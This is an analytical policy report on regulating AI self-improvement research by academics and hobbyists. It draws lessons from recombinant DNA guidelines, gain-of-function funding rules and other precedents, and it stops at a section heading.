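# How rules reach academics and hobbyists: precedents from recombinant DNA to DIY biology, and what they imply for AI self-improvement research

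## Who the rule would have to reach, and what they do

AI self-improvement work is research in which an AI system makes itself more capable by changing its own code, training or tools, or builds a more capable successor. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It stayed theoretical for half a century. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026), that changed quickly, and the frontier AI companies now pursue self-improvement, with at least one startup doing little else.

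A government that wants rules for those companies can call their executives to a meeting. But university groups and hobbyists do this work too. They are a diffuse research community, meaning many researchers spread across separate universities, clubs or homes, and no small set of firms could pass a rule on to them all. A rule for them needs a lever to act through, such as a grant, a licence, a supplier, a publication or a criminal penalty.

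### Self-improvement on a small budget

Most of the university systems are coding agents, which are language models with ordinary software around them (prompts, file-editing tools, a loop that runs tests and tries again). Researchers call that software the scaffold. A coding agent can edit its own scaffold because the scaffold is code.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that most later systems follow. Its agent read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature, wrote it into its own code and was then tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked programming tasks. Versions that still worked went into an archive, from which the program chose parents for the next round. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in several programming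 languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of such a search at upwards of $22,000 on SWE-bench and set out to reduce it. Fu is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the other two are at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. They found that nearly all the money went on testing. Testing one new version on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6, while the step in which the agent rewrites itself cost 12 cents. So they had another language model read the code of two versions and pick the better one, at about 4 cents a comparison, comparing each new version with up to ten strong ones. A standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry) turns these comparisons into a strength score for each version, and only the versions that look promising get the $6 test early.

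With OpenAI's o3-mini, 30 rounds of this raised the agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%. The run took under five hours and used 42 hours of processor time and $150 in API credits. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The language model ran on its provider's servers, so the researchers needed only ordinary processors.

The size of these gains is less certain. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, kept 145 Polyglot exercises out of the search and scored the final agent on those alone. Averaged over twelve runs, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 57.4% to 65.2%, and one built on GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4%. Fu and colleagues' final test covered all 225 exercises, apparently including the 50 that had steered the search, which would inflate the result somewhat. But the models and starting scaffolds also differ, so the gap between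 gains of 8 and 21 points does not measure that inflation. Some groups report much larger gains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. They used a Chinese model with open weights, meaning published numerical parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

All four systems keep the language model frozen and change only the software around it. Zhang and colleagues think an agent could also rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they left that for later because training costs so much.

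A hobbyist can have an agent work on a training script today if the model being trained is tiny. In autoresearch, which Karpathy (2026) released in March on the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats overnight. (Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, but many of the people who copied his project are presumably amateurs.) According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may change anything in one file, including the model's design and size, but may not touch the data or the scoring code. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better.

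The original setup uses one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. On that hardware, the team of agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) ran 75 experiments and kept seven improvements. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) moved the task to an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, where a single agent made moderate progress and then stalled. Nekkalapu (2026), in *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!*, ran more than 40 experiments in a night. Verdent, a software vendor, relays a press report that Karpathy's own agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's old GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

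So neither kind of project has an AI improving the model it runs on. The university agents rewrite the software around their model but leave the model itself unchanged, and autoresearch improves a model far weaker than the agent doing the improving. Other cases look like ordinary use. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing somebody's software.

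### Why anyone proposes to restrict this

The proposal comes from a plan aimed mainly at much larger projects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think such an AI would plausibly cause human extinction if it came before anyone knew how to align it with human interests. They accept that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet.

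Most of the draft is about computing. It regulates training runs by how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, they use. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than that of 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues picked 16 partly to leave hobbyists alone, since very few individuals own that many. A set of 16 would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

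Better algorithms weaken these limits over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and so escape monitoring. At the sixtyfold rate, this would happen in about 13 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually be enough to train something dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather stop research on better algorithms, though they concede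 that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Barnett agrees that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some research restrictions, but he co-wrote the draft treaty, so his agreement adds little independent support.

The argument concerns algorithmic progress as a whole and does not show how much of it comes from universities and homes. An 11% saving on a small training run is minor compared with a threefold fall each year. Such savings might still matter if they accumulate and carry over to large models, and many past advances took little computing to find.

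Article VIII of the draft sets out the restricted research. It covers:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites so that it escapes monitoring
- advances in making AI chips
- better chip designs

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it does not advance general abilities. A new international body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor and report, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. States could not assist prohibited research in any way. The draft lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it as forms of assistance, and these activities make up most of what a university does.

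The article does not quantify "significantly" or "dramatically", and it leaves the line between controlled and prohibited work to the new body, which could also redraw the categories later. Each country would set its own penalties. The article lists *training* methods, so it might not cover an agent that rewrites its scaffold around a frozen model. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that they want to stop better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. Whether the article covers such agents matters because Fu and colleagues' system trained nothing, so the limits on computing would not apply to it.

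Some safety research is also hard to classify. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that attacks a model, searches for a training recipe that would resist the attacks, and promotes the safest new version that has kept its abilities. Across four models, the loop reduced the average success rate of one kind of attack absent from the training from 86% to 31%. Replacing the safety score with an ability score would make the loop search for more capable models, and Article VIII does not settle whether building the original safety loop is restricted.

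The rule on chips exempts hobbyists by setting a minimum threshold, but Article VIII, which covers research, has none. Read literally, it applies to a person with one graphics card as much as to a company. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, arguing that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. That describes professors fairly well, but the approach gives governments much less leverage over a hobbyist with a gaming card.

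### Four groups, and how many people are in them

The best way to enforce a rule depends on what a person stands to lose. Grant-funded academics must follow conditions that their institution accepts in return for public research money. Academics and independent researchers without public grants aren't bound by those conditions, but most of them want to publish and many have an employer. Hobbyists may have no wish to publish and no employer to answer to. Groups abroad are subject to another government. These categories overlap, since a professor with a federal grant may also run autoresearch at home as a hobby.

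Nobody seems to have counted any of the four groups, so every size here is a guess based on figures collected for other purposes. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025.

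The conference figure includes company staff and people from every country, so grant-funded academics in the United States probably number well under 70,000 across all of AI, and those who work on self-improvement a small fraction of that. The same upper limit applies to academics and independents without grants, whom no figure counts separately. A doctoral student could pay for Fu and colleagues' $150 run out of pocket, so the lack of a grant need not keep anyone out of this kind of work.

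The best proxy for the number of hobbyists is the following of autoresearch itself. Verdent reports that it had over 66,000 stars (in effect, bookmarks) and 9,600 forks (personal copies) by early April 2026, within weeks of its release. Some people who forked it never ran it, others ran it without forking it, and some users do this work for a living. A reasonable guess is that several thousand people have tried it, with Hugging Face's 8 million users as a very loose upper bound.

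There is no count of groups abroad either, but they are clearly not marginal. Of the five academic systems above, only Darzi and colleagues' comes entirely from American institutions. Zhang and colleagues worked in Canada and at Sakana AI, Liu and colleagues in China and Munich, and Zheng and colleagues in China and Singapore. Five papers are too few to represent the field, but a rule that bound only Americans would have missed most of this work.

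Scher and colleagues are reassured by their belief that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research, but AI may increase that number. Conitzer, acting as an ordinary user, supplied almost none of the skill when he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch. It did so with no help beyond a single prompt, then tried out improvements when he asked for them. He says the model was poor because he had little computing power to give it. Barnett concedes that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research.

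### The precedents

Governments and research communities have tried to govern each of these groups in other fields. Scher and colleagues cite two of these cases, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the American controls on cryptography.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources and can replicate in a living cell. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and the dispute is over research that makes agents more dangerous. DIY biology means experiments done at home or in community labs, outside universities, companies and government laboratories. An export control requires people to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or sharing them with foreign nationals.

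| Precedent | Main dates | People targeted | Lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar 1975; US guidelines since 1976 | Biologists at institutions with federal health research money | Funding condition |
| Gain-of-function | US funding pause 2014–2017; case-by-case review afterwards | Virologists with federal grants | Withholding of grants |
| DIY biology | Movement from 2008; codes of ethics 2011 | Amateurs in homes and community labs | Voluntary norms |
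| Hobby licensing | US amateur radio from 1912; drones from 2015 | Radio amateurs and drone flyers | Licence, test or registration |
| Cryptography | 1970s to 1996, with further loosening in 2000 | Academics, programmers and software firms | Export control |
| 3D-printed firearms | 2013 onwards | People who share design files or print guns at home | Export control, then state criminal law |

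## Defining which experiments need permission

Every rule has to define which experiments it covers. The draft treaty leaves most of that work to a future body. Over fifty years, US biology regulators have tried three approaches: sorting experiments into tiers, listing particular agents and types of experiment, and naming the outcomes they want to avoid.

### Tiers

The current guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, cover recombinant DNA and closely related molecules, including synthetic DNA and RNA (NIH, 2024). Institutions accept the guidelines as a condition of funding, and each has an institutional biosafety committee that reviews the work locally. The guidelines sort every experiment with these molecules into one of six tiers.

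| Category | What has to happen | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| III-A | The NIH director and the local committee approve it first, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug-resistance trait that it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | NIH's policy office and the local committee approve it first | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin |
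| III-C | The local committee and any other regulators approve it first | A gene therapy trial |
| III-D | The local committee approves it first | Making a genetically modified fruit fly |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the committee on starting, and the committee reviews it afterwards | Making a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment |
| III-F | Nothing | Buying such a mouse |

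Category III-E is also the default for experiments that fit no other category, so the local committee hears about work that NIH did not anticipate. NIH needs a default because, as it admits, the guidelines "will never be complete or final". It also calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and some institutions deal with the uncertainty by requiring more paperwork than NIH does. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* requires researchers to register even exempt experiments, as well as anything they are unsure how to classify.

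The main problem with the NIH guidelines is that they select experiments by technique, which is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory growing a deadly but unmodified virus is outside the guidelines (other rules may cover it), while one putting a harmless gene into a petunia may have to notify its committee.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), with comments due by 19 October, would cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins, prions, and genetic changes made by older methods, such as chemicals or radiation. It would no longer cover modified plants. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), a single committee member could approve several kinds of low-risk work, which the current guidelines do not allow. Research on a new agent with no recommended containment level would go to NIH, and an agent would not be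 presumed safe just because it was missing from the lists of dangerous ones.

### Lists

Dual-use research is work that could do good but that someone could also misuse to cause harm. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required federal agencies to review a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and was work that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. If a project met both conditions, officials then asked whether the results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat".

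A list is quick to use. A biologist who worked only with baker's yeast could see in a minute that the policy did not apply.

But the list contained no coronaviruses. Less than three years later, in October 2014, the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and the last two are coronaviruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that a 2024 revision widened the list to every agent on the federal register of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For the cases that worried people most, the revision stopped relying on a list and added a category for pathogens that an experiment makes capable of causing a pandemic, whatever the starting agent.

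### Outcomes

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, has no list of agents at all. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

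1. enhancing the agent's harmful consequences
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of an immunization
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate
5. altering its host range or tropism (the species or tissues it can infect)
6. enhancing the susceptibility of a human, animal or plant population to it
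7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

These seven effects are almost the same as in 2012, but the other half of the test now depends on a judgement about consequences instead of the 15 names. The government defines these consequences as substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions and trade losses in a farm commodity.

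That makes the definition much harder to apply before an experiment starts. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome gets no federal money, while research that "could potentially result in" one may get money if independent reviewers decide it falls outside the banned category. The government gives no probability threshold to separate the two. Elsewhere it explains that an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This helps somewhat, but "could potentially" may not mean the same thing.

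Researchers could also make a virus more virulent or transmissible unintentionally, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The July 2026 policy handles this by requiring them to keep reassessing the work and to stop if it may meet the definition. A project that was fundable when it began can therefore become prohibited because of its results.

People disagree about whether a rule covers an experiment even after seeing the results. NIH funded a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers modified a bat coronavirus and found that the new versions could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered it. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly decided that the study fell outside the pause. Much of the dispute was about the baseline, since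 whether a change counts as a gain depends on what you compare the new virus with.

DNA suppliers have a similar problem. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that from 13 October they must catch orders for sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not the sequences resemble something on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

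### What happens when the work is software

Under the July 2026 policy, purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, or a foreign institution or person, that US officials have named as a concern. The exemption covers software that designs new biological agents. An American biologist can design such an agent on a computer without breaking the policy, but comes under it when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Similarly, NIH's draft counts organisms designed with the help of AI as novel agents but applies only to laboratory work.

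Exempting computational work makes sense in a biology rule, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it in a laboratory. AI self-improvement work has no equivalent step, since an agent's rewritten code is ready to run. If a drafter replaced "biological agent" with "AI system" and kept the exemption, the rule would cover nothing. Without the exemption, it would cover people writing and running code on their own computers, which the government chose not to prohibit in biology.

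The one restriction on computation depends on who takes part, which an official can check more easily than what a program might lead to. It would do little about a hobbyist working alone in Ohio. The exemption may not last. The White House plans a group to monitor work where biology and AI meet, and Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research should reflect risks from AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

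### Three AI experiments under three definitions

Suppose someone wrote an AI rule in each of the three styles, without the exemption. The wording is invented but stays close to the biology texts.

- **Tiers.** The rule covers any work in which an AI system changes the code, training or tools of an AI system, itself included. New training methods for general-purpose models need federal approval. Changes to a model's parameters need approval from a local committee. Everything else needs notice, except edits that a person approves one at a time, which are exempt.
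- **List.** The government publishes a list of the most capable models. Anyone who wants to run an automated retraining loop on a listed model, or test a new training method on one, needs permission.
- **Outcome.** Permission is necessary for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a large rise in an AI system's general abilities, or a large cut in the computing they require, and that could result in significant negative societal consequences.

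In the first of three hypothetical experiments, an agent on a laptop edits its own prompts while the language model behind it runs unchanged on a company's servers. In the second, an agent spends a weekend fine-tuning (further training) an open-weight model on eight rented H100s, testing each version and keeping the best. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, this uses about a seventh of the computing that would trigger monitoring under their treaty. In the third, an agent tries to invent a training method that needs less computing and tests its ideas on very small models.

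| | Tiers | List | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent edits its own prompts | Caught (notice only) | Missed | Probably missed |
| Fine-tuning loop on eight chips | Caught (committee approval) | Caught only if the model is listed | Depends on the reviewer |
| Agent designs a training method | Caught (federal approval) | Missed | Probably caught |
| Ordinary work caught by mistake | A spam filter that retrains itself every night | A hospital's automatic retraining of a listed model to summarise its notes | A student's thesis on cheaper training |

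The tiers cover all three because they depend only on what the AI system is changing. They share a weakness with the NIH guidelines, though, since a person who invents the same training method by hand needs no permission. The transformer, for example, would have needed none because people designed it. A rule worded to cover only an AI system changing *its own* training might also miss the agent that designs a training method, because that agent works on small models rather than on itself.

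The list works worst, and it misses the most important experiment, in which someone develops a training method on tiny, unlisted models that may carry over to large ones. It also handles the fine-tuning loop badly, because anyone can modify a model with open weights and publish the result under a new name. The government would have to decide whether every such copy counts and update the list with every release.

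The outcome definition probably covers the training method because the agent *seeks* a large cut in computing, but so does a good deal of ordinary machine-learning research. Reviewers then have to use the clause about societal consequences to distinguish the student's thesis from the dangerous project, with very little information to guide them. Asking about the odds of success doesn't help much. On the reported figures for Karpathy's agent, a single experiment had roughly a 3% chance of finding an improvement, while the whole run was nearly certain to find one. A reviewer could honestly call the risk small or large depending on which the application described.

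The fine-tuning loop also has the baseline problem, because the model may end up much better than it was on Friday and still be worse than one that anybody can download. The same is true of the agent on the laptop. Nobody knows whether gains like those Fu and colleagues' agent made on programming exercises amount to a large rise in general abilities.

Tiers seem to be the best starting point for people working outside institutions. Someone at home can tell whether a program is retraining a model, but can't be expected to forecast effects on national security. Universities have committees that could make such judgements, so a rule for them could add an outcome test that moves unusual cases up a tier. Tiers also cover harmless work, such as the spam filter, and limiting this depends on good exemptions. NIH has had nearly fifty years to write its exemptions and is still reducing paperwork for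 low-risk experiments.

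## Tying the rule to research money: the recombinant DNA guidelines

For fifty years, NIH has used grant money to enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines, which no act of Congress requires American biologists to follow. There is now a record of who complied, who didn't and what happened to them.

### From a moratorium to a grant condition

The rules grew out of doubts about a single experiment. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, suggested that his student Janet Mertz join a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a course the next year, other participants worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and one phoned Berg to talk him out of it. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment.

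The worry came back in 1973, when researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began splicing genes in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, which Berg chaired. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, the committee asked researchers everywhere to join its members in "voluntarily deferring" certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. It also asked NIH to devise guidelines and called for an international meeting.

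That meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) puts attendance at 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The participants agreed that the work should go ahead, with stricter containment for experiments that might be more hazardous. On the day the conference ended, a new NIH advisory committee met and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The voluntary moratorium had lasted about seven months, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violations.

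NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and set safety precautions for the rest. Congress then came close to replacing them with a statute. Its members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and in March 1977 most people involved expected one to pass.

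None of the bills became law. Some members of Congress wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Biologists were coming to agree that the risk of an accident was low, and the first cloned mammalian genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against legislation. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also preferred guidelines to a law because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily.

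NIH used that freedom in January 1979, when it eased the containment rules for experiments with *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, after none of these experiments had caused harm. The revision also made the researchers' own institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. Shipp and Patterson (2003), in *The National Institutes of Health System for Enhancing the Science, Safety*, report that NIH's national advisory committee at first reviewed every recombinant DNA experiment, then stopped reviewing one class after another as the risks proved low. By 2003 the experiments it still reviewed included those that put genes into people and those that gave microbes certain drug-resistance traits.

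### How one grant binds a whole university

The 1976 guidelines covered only research that NIH supported, so a laboratory could do the same experiment with a foundation's money and ignore them. By 1980 NIH had closed this gap by attaching the duty to the institution instead of the project. The system now works as follows:

1. A university accepts NIH support for recombinant DNA research. The guidelines then apply to every recombinant DNA project that the university conducts or sponsors, whoever pays for it.
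2. The university sets up an institutional biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to it. It registers the committee with NIH and reports changes in membership every year.
3. The committee reviews the facilities, procedures, training and containment for each project, before or after the work starts depending on the tier.
4. The university reports significant problems, violations and research-related accidents to NIH within 30 days. It must report some exposures immediately.
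5. If the university breaks these rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research. It can also require its own prior approval for any or all such projects there.

A plant scientist who is funded by a seed company and has never applied to NIH must still register her recombinant DNA experiments with the committee if anybody in the medical school has an NIH grant for such work. Shipp and Patterson, who both worked at NIH, say this is because safety practices protect a building only if everybody in it follows them. If a company has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, the guidelines also apply to any such project it funds elsewhere.

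The fifth step gives researchers a reason to watch each other, because a violation by one laboratory could leave every other gene-splicing laboratory on campus waiting for NIH's approval.

NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) require anyone who receives NIH support for such research to have a sponsoring institution that takes on the duties set out in the guidelines, so individuals can't avoid institutional oversight by applying alone. The guidelines also require NIH-funded research abroad to follow the host country's rules. If the country has none, an NIH-recognised committee must review the project and the host government must accept it in writing.

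NIH (2002) issued a reminder that the condition covered privately funded projects. A year later, Shipp and Patterson complained that people often missed this point, and added that the word "guidelines" did not make compliance optional. The current grant terms, in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, are clearer. They open by stating that the rules apply to "NIH-funded and non-NIH-funded" projects.

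### Companies and others without grants

NIH hoped from the start that scientists it did not fund, in the United States and abroad, would also adopt the guidelines. In 1976 it published them before finishing the environmental study that the law required, partly because it thought that publishing quickly would help persuade these scientists. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the guidelines.

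Accounts differ on why American companies followed the guidelines. Cook-Deegan says privately funded researchers did so voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel private laboratories to comply. Both could be true of the same company. One that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need the FDA's approval, so it had good reason to follow the guidelines before anyone ordered it to.

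Neither account says how many companies complied, but the National Library of Medicine says few private laboratories were using the technique then. Holdouts would therefore have been easy to notice. According to Cook-Deegan, scientists in general complied at first because they feared the hazard itself, and later because they understood that a breach could destroy public trust and bring restrictions on the whole field. The second motive applied to companies at least as much as to universities, because Congress could pass a law that covered both.

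So "voluntary" compliance here depended on other pressures, most of which don't affect an amateur. A person with no product to license and no investors would have had only fear of an accident and some loyalty to the field as reasons to comply.

### The known violations

Four cases from the guidelines' first years became public. One turned out not to be a violation.

| Case | What happened | How it came to light | Consequence |
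| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCSF, early 1977 | Two researchers cloned rat genes with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified | An article in *Science* on 30 September 1977 | Investigations, a Senate hearing and "no further action" |
| Harvard Medical School, soon afterwards | NIH had no formal agreement on file for Charles Thomas's experiments | A freedom-of-information request by an environmental group | NIH put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months, then cleared him |
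| University of California, San Diego, 1980 | Ian Kennedy accidentally cloned the wrong virus | Kennedy acknowledged it publicly | A one-day suspension |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), July 1980 | Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission | Rumours among researchers, an NIH inquiry, then a newspaper report | Loss of his post and of one grant's funding, with conditions on his other grants |

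The UCSF case began with a misunderstanding. In mid-January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new carrier, but the director still had to certify it. A young researcher in San Francisco heard the news by phone from a meeting in Miami and told Axel Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months and thought the approval meant he could use the carrier. Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, but the work continued until he had confirmed in early March that he had the rat insulin gene. He did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the experiment with a carrier that NIH had certified. His superiors announced the result in May and did not mention the first attempt.

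Nobody was in danger. The banned carrier, which NIH certified that July, was safer than the one Ullrich used the second time. But the official investigations were not very thorough. When the university later fought a drug company over the insulin patent, the case brought out evidence the investigators had missed, and the judge's 1995 decision cast doubt on some of their findings. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team under the same rules was taking much longer.

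Kennedy was suspended after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from his laboratory, and the university lifted the suspension once the laboratory was secure, according to AP's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended*. The suspension was therefore hardly a punishment for cloning the wrong virus, an error that Science News' *The Wrong Virus* covered in August 1980. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations and omits this case, so his total is too low by at least one.

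Cline broke the rules deliberately. He ran a division of UCLA's medical school and wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' cells. In May 1979 he and his colleagues applied to UCLA's committee on human subjects. The university's biosafety committee also had grounds to review the plan, and at first each committee left the review to the other. Cline then proposed to cut up the DNA before use so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the biosafety committee would not need to review it. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature.

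In July 1980, before UCLA had decided on his application, he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients that he would not. UCLA's committee rejected the application the day after he finished.

Rumours soon spread among blood specialists. An NIH scientist heard them and told a bioethicist at NIH's hospital, who phoned Cline. Cline denied them. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily from his post during its investigation (The Harvard Crimson, *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist*, 1980), and he later resigned.

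Cline appealed against the financial penalty and lost. GAB (1982), the ruling of the health department's grant appeals board, shows that NIH could withhold money from one project because of a researcher's conduct in another. Cline had performed the experiments with non-federal money that UCLA administered, although NIH had supported the early stages. NIH withheld $162,283 from a study of gene transfer in mice, for which he had sought funding at about the time he treated the patients. It also attached conditions to his other grants and required its own approval for any future recombinant DNA work of his that the guidelines covered. Cook-Deegan writes that several grants ended early, which may reflect later decisions.

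Cline argued that UCLA's committee was slow and lacked the expertise to judge his plan. The board replied that a faulty process would not excuse him. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt him more than the lost money, and that this was fair if Cline had acted to enhance his reputation.

No biosafety committee appears to have found the problem in any of the four cases. They came to light through journalists, campaigners, gossip and the researcher himself. NIH's recombinant DNA office admitted in the 1970s that it was "desperately understaffed". The four cases are therefore a minimum, since someone who broke the rules quietly, with no famous result and no jealous rivals, had a good chance of escaping notice.

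### Checking the committees

Checking that a committee exists is easier than checking that it does anything. Registration gives NIH a list of members, but a committee with a full list may rarely meet. Its minutes are better evidence of its activity, but institutions have had to post them online only since June 2025. Before that, an outsider had to ask for the records to find out whether a committee had discussed an experiment.

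Even good records may not settle a case. The National Science Foundation, another federal funder, also makes the NIH guidelines a condition of its awards. Its inspector general's office, in NSF OIG (2021), describes an allegation that the experiments in a published paper lacked committee approval. Experts said that some of the experiments needed approval and that the approvals on file did not seem to cover them. The investigators then worked out who had done what and found that the work had taken place at two universities. They cleared the researcher whom the foundation had funded, because nothing done at his university needed approval. Joint projects are common in science, and each committee reviews only the work at its own institution.

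NIH's planned replacement for the guidelines would open more of these records to the public. NIH announced the overhaul in September 2025 and held six regional listening sessions between then and February 2026. Under NIH's August draft, an institution could not begin covered research until NIH had approved its written assurance of compliance, which would last up to four years. Institutions would also have to write their minutes on a standard template and keep them online for at least five years.

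NIH also proposes that institutions post every incident report on their own websites, including reports on minor incidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. At present, members of the public have to file a freedom-of-information request to read an incident report. A new national centre would collect and analyse data on accidents and near misses.

The draft policy would also apply to any institution that receives NIH funding, whereas the current guidelines apply only to those that receive it for recombinant DNA research. A grant for a sleep study could therefore bring every biology laboratory on campus under the policy. Violations could affect an institution's future funding as well as its current awards.

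Like the 1976 guidelines, the draft policy would not bind people who have no NIH money. The draft encourages them to follow it anyway, and NIH has asked the public for ways to persuade them.

### Why most people complied

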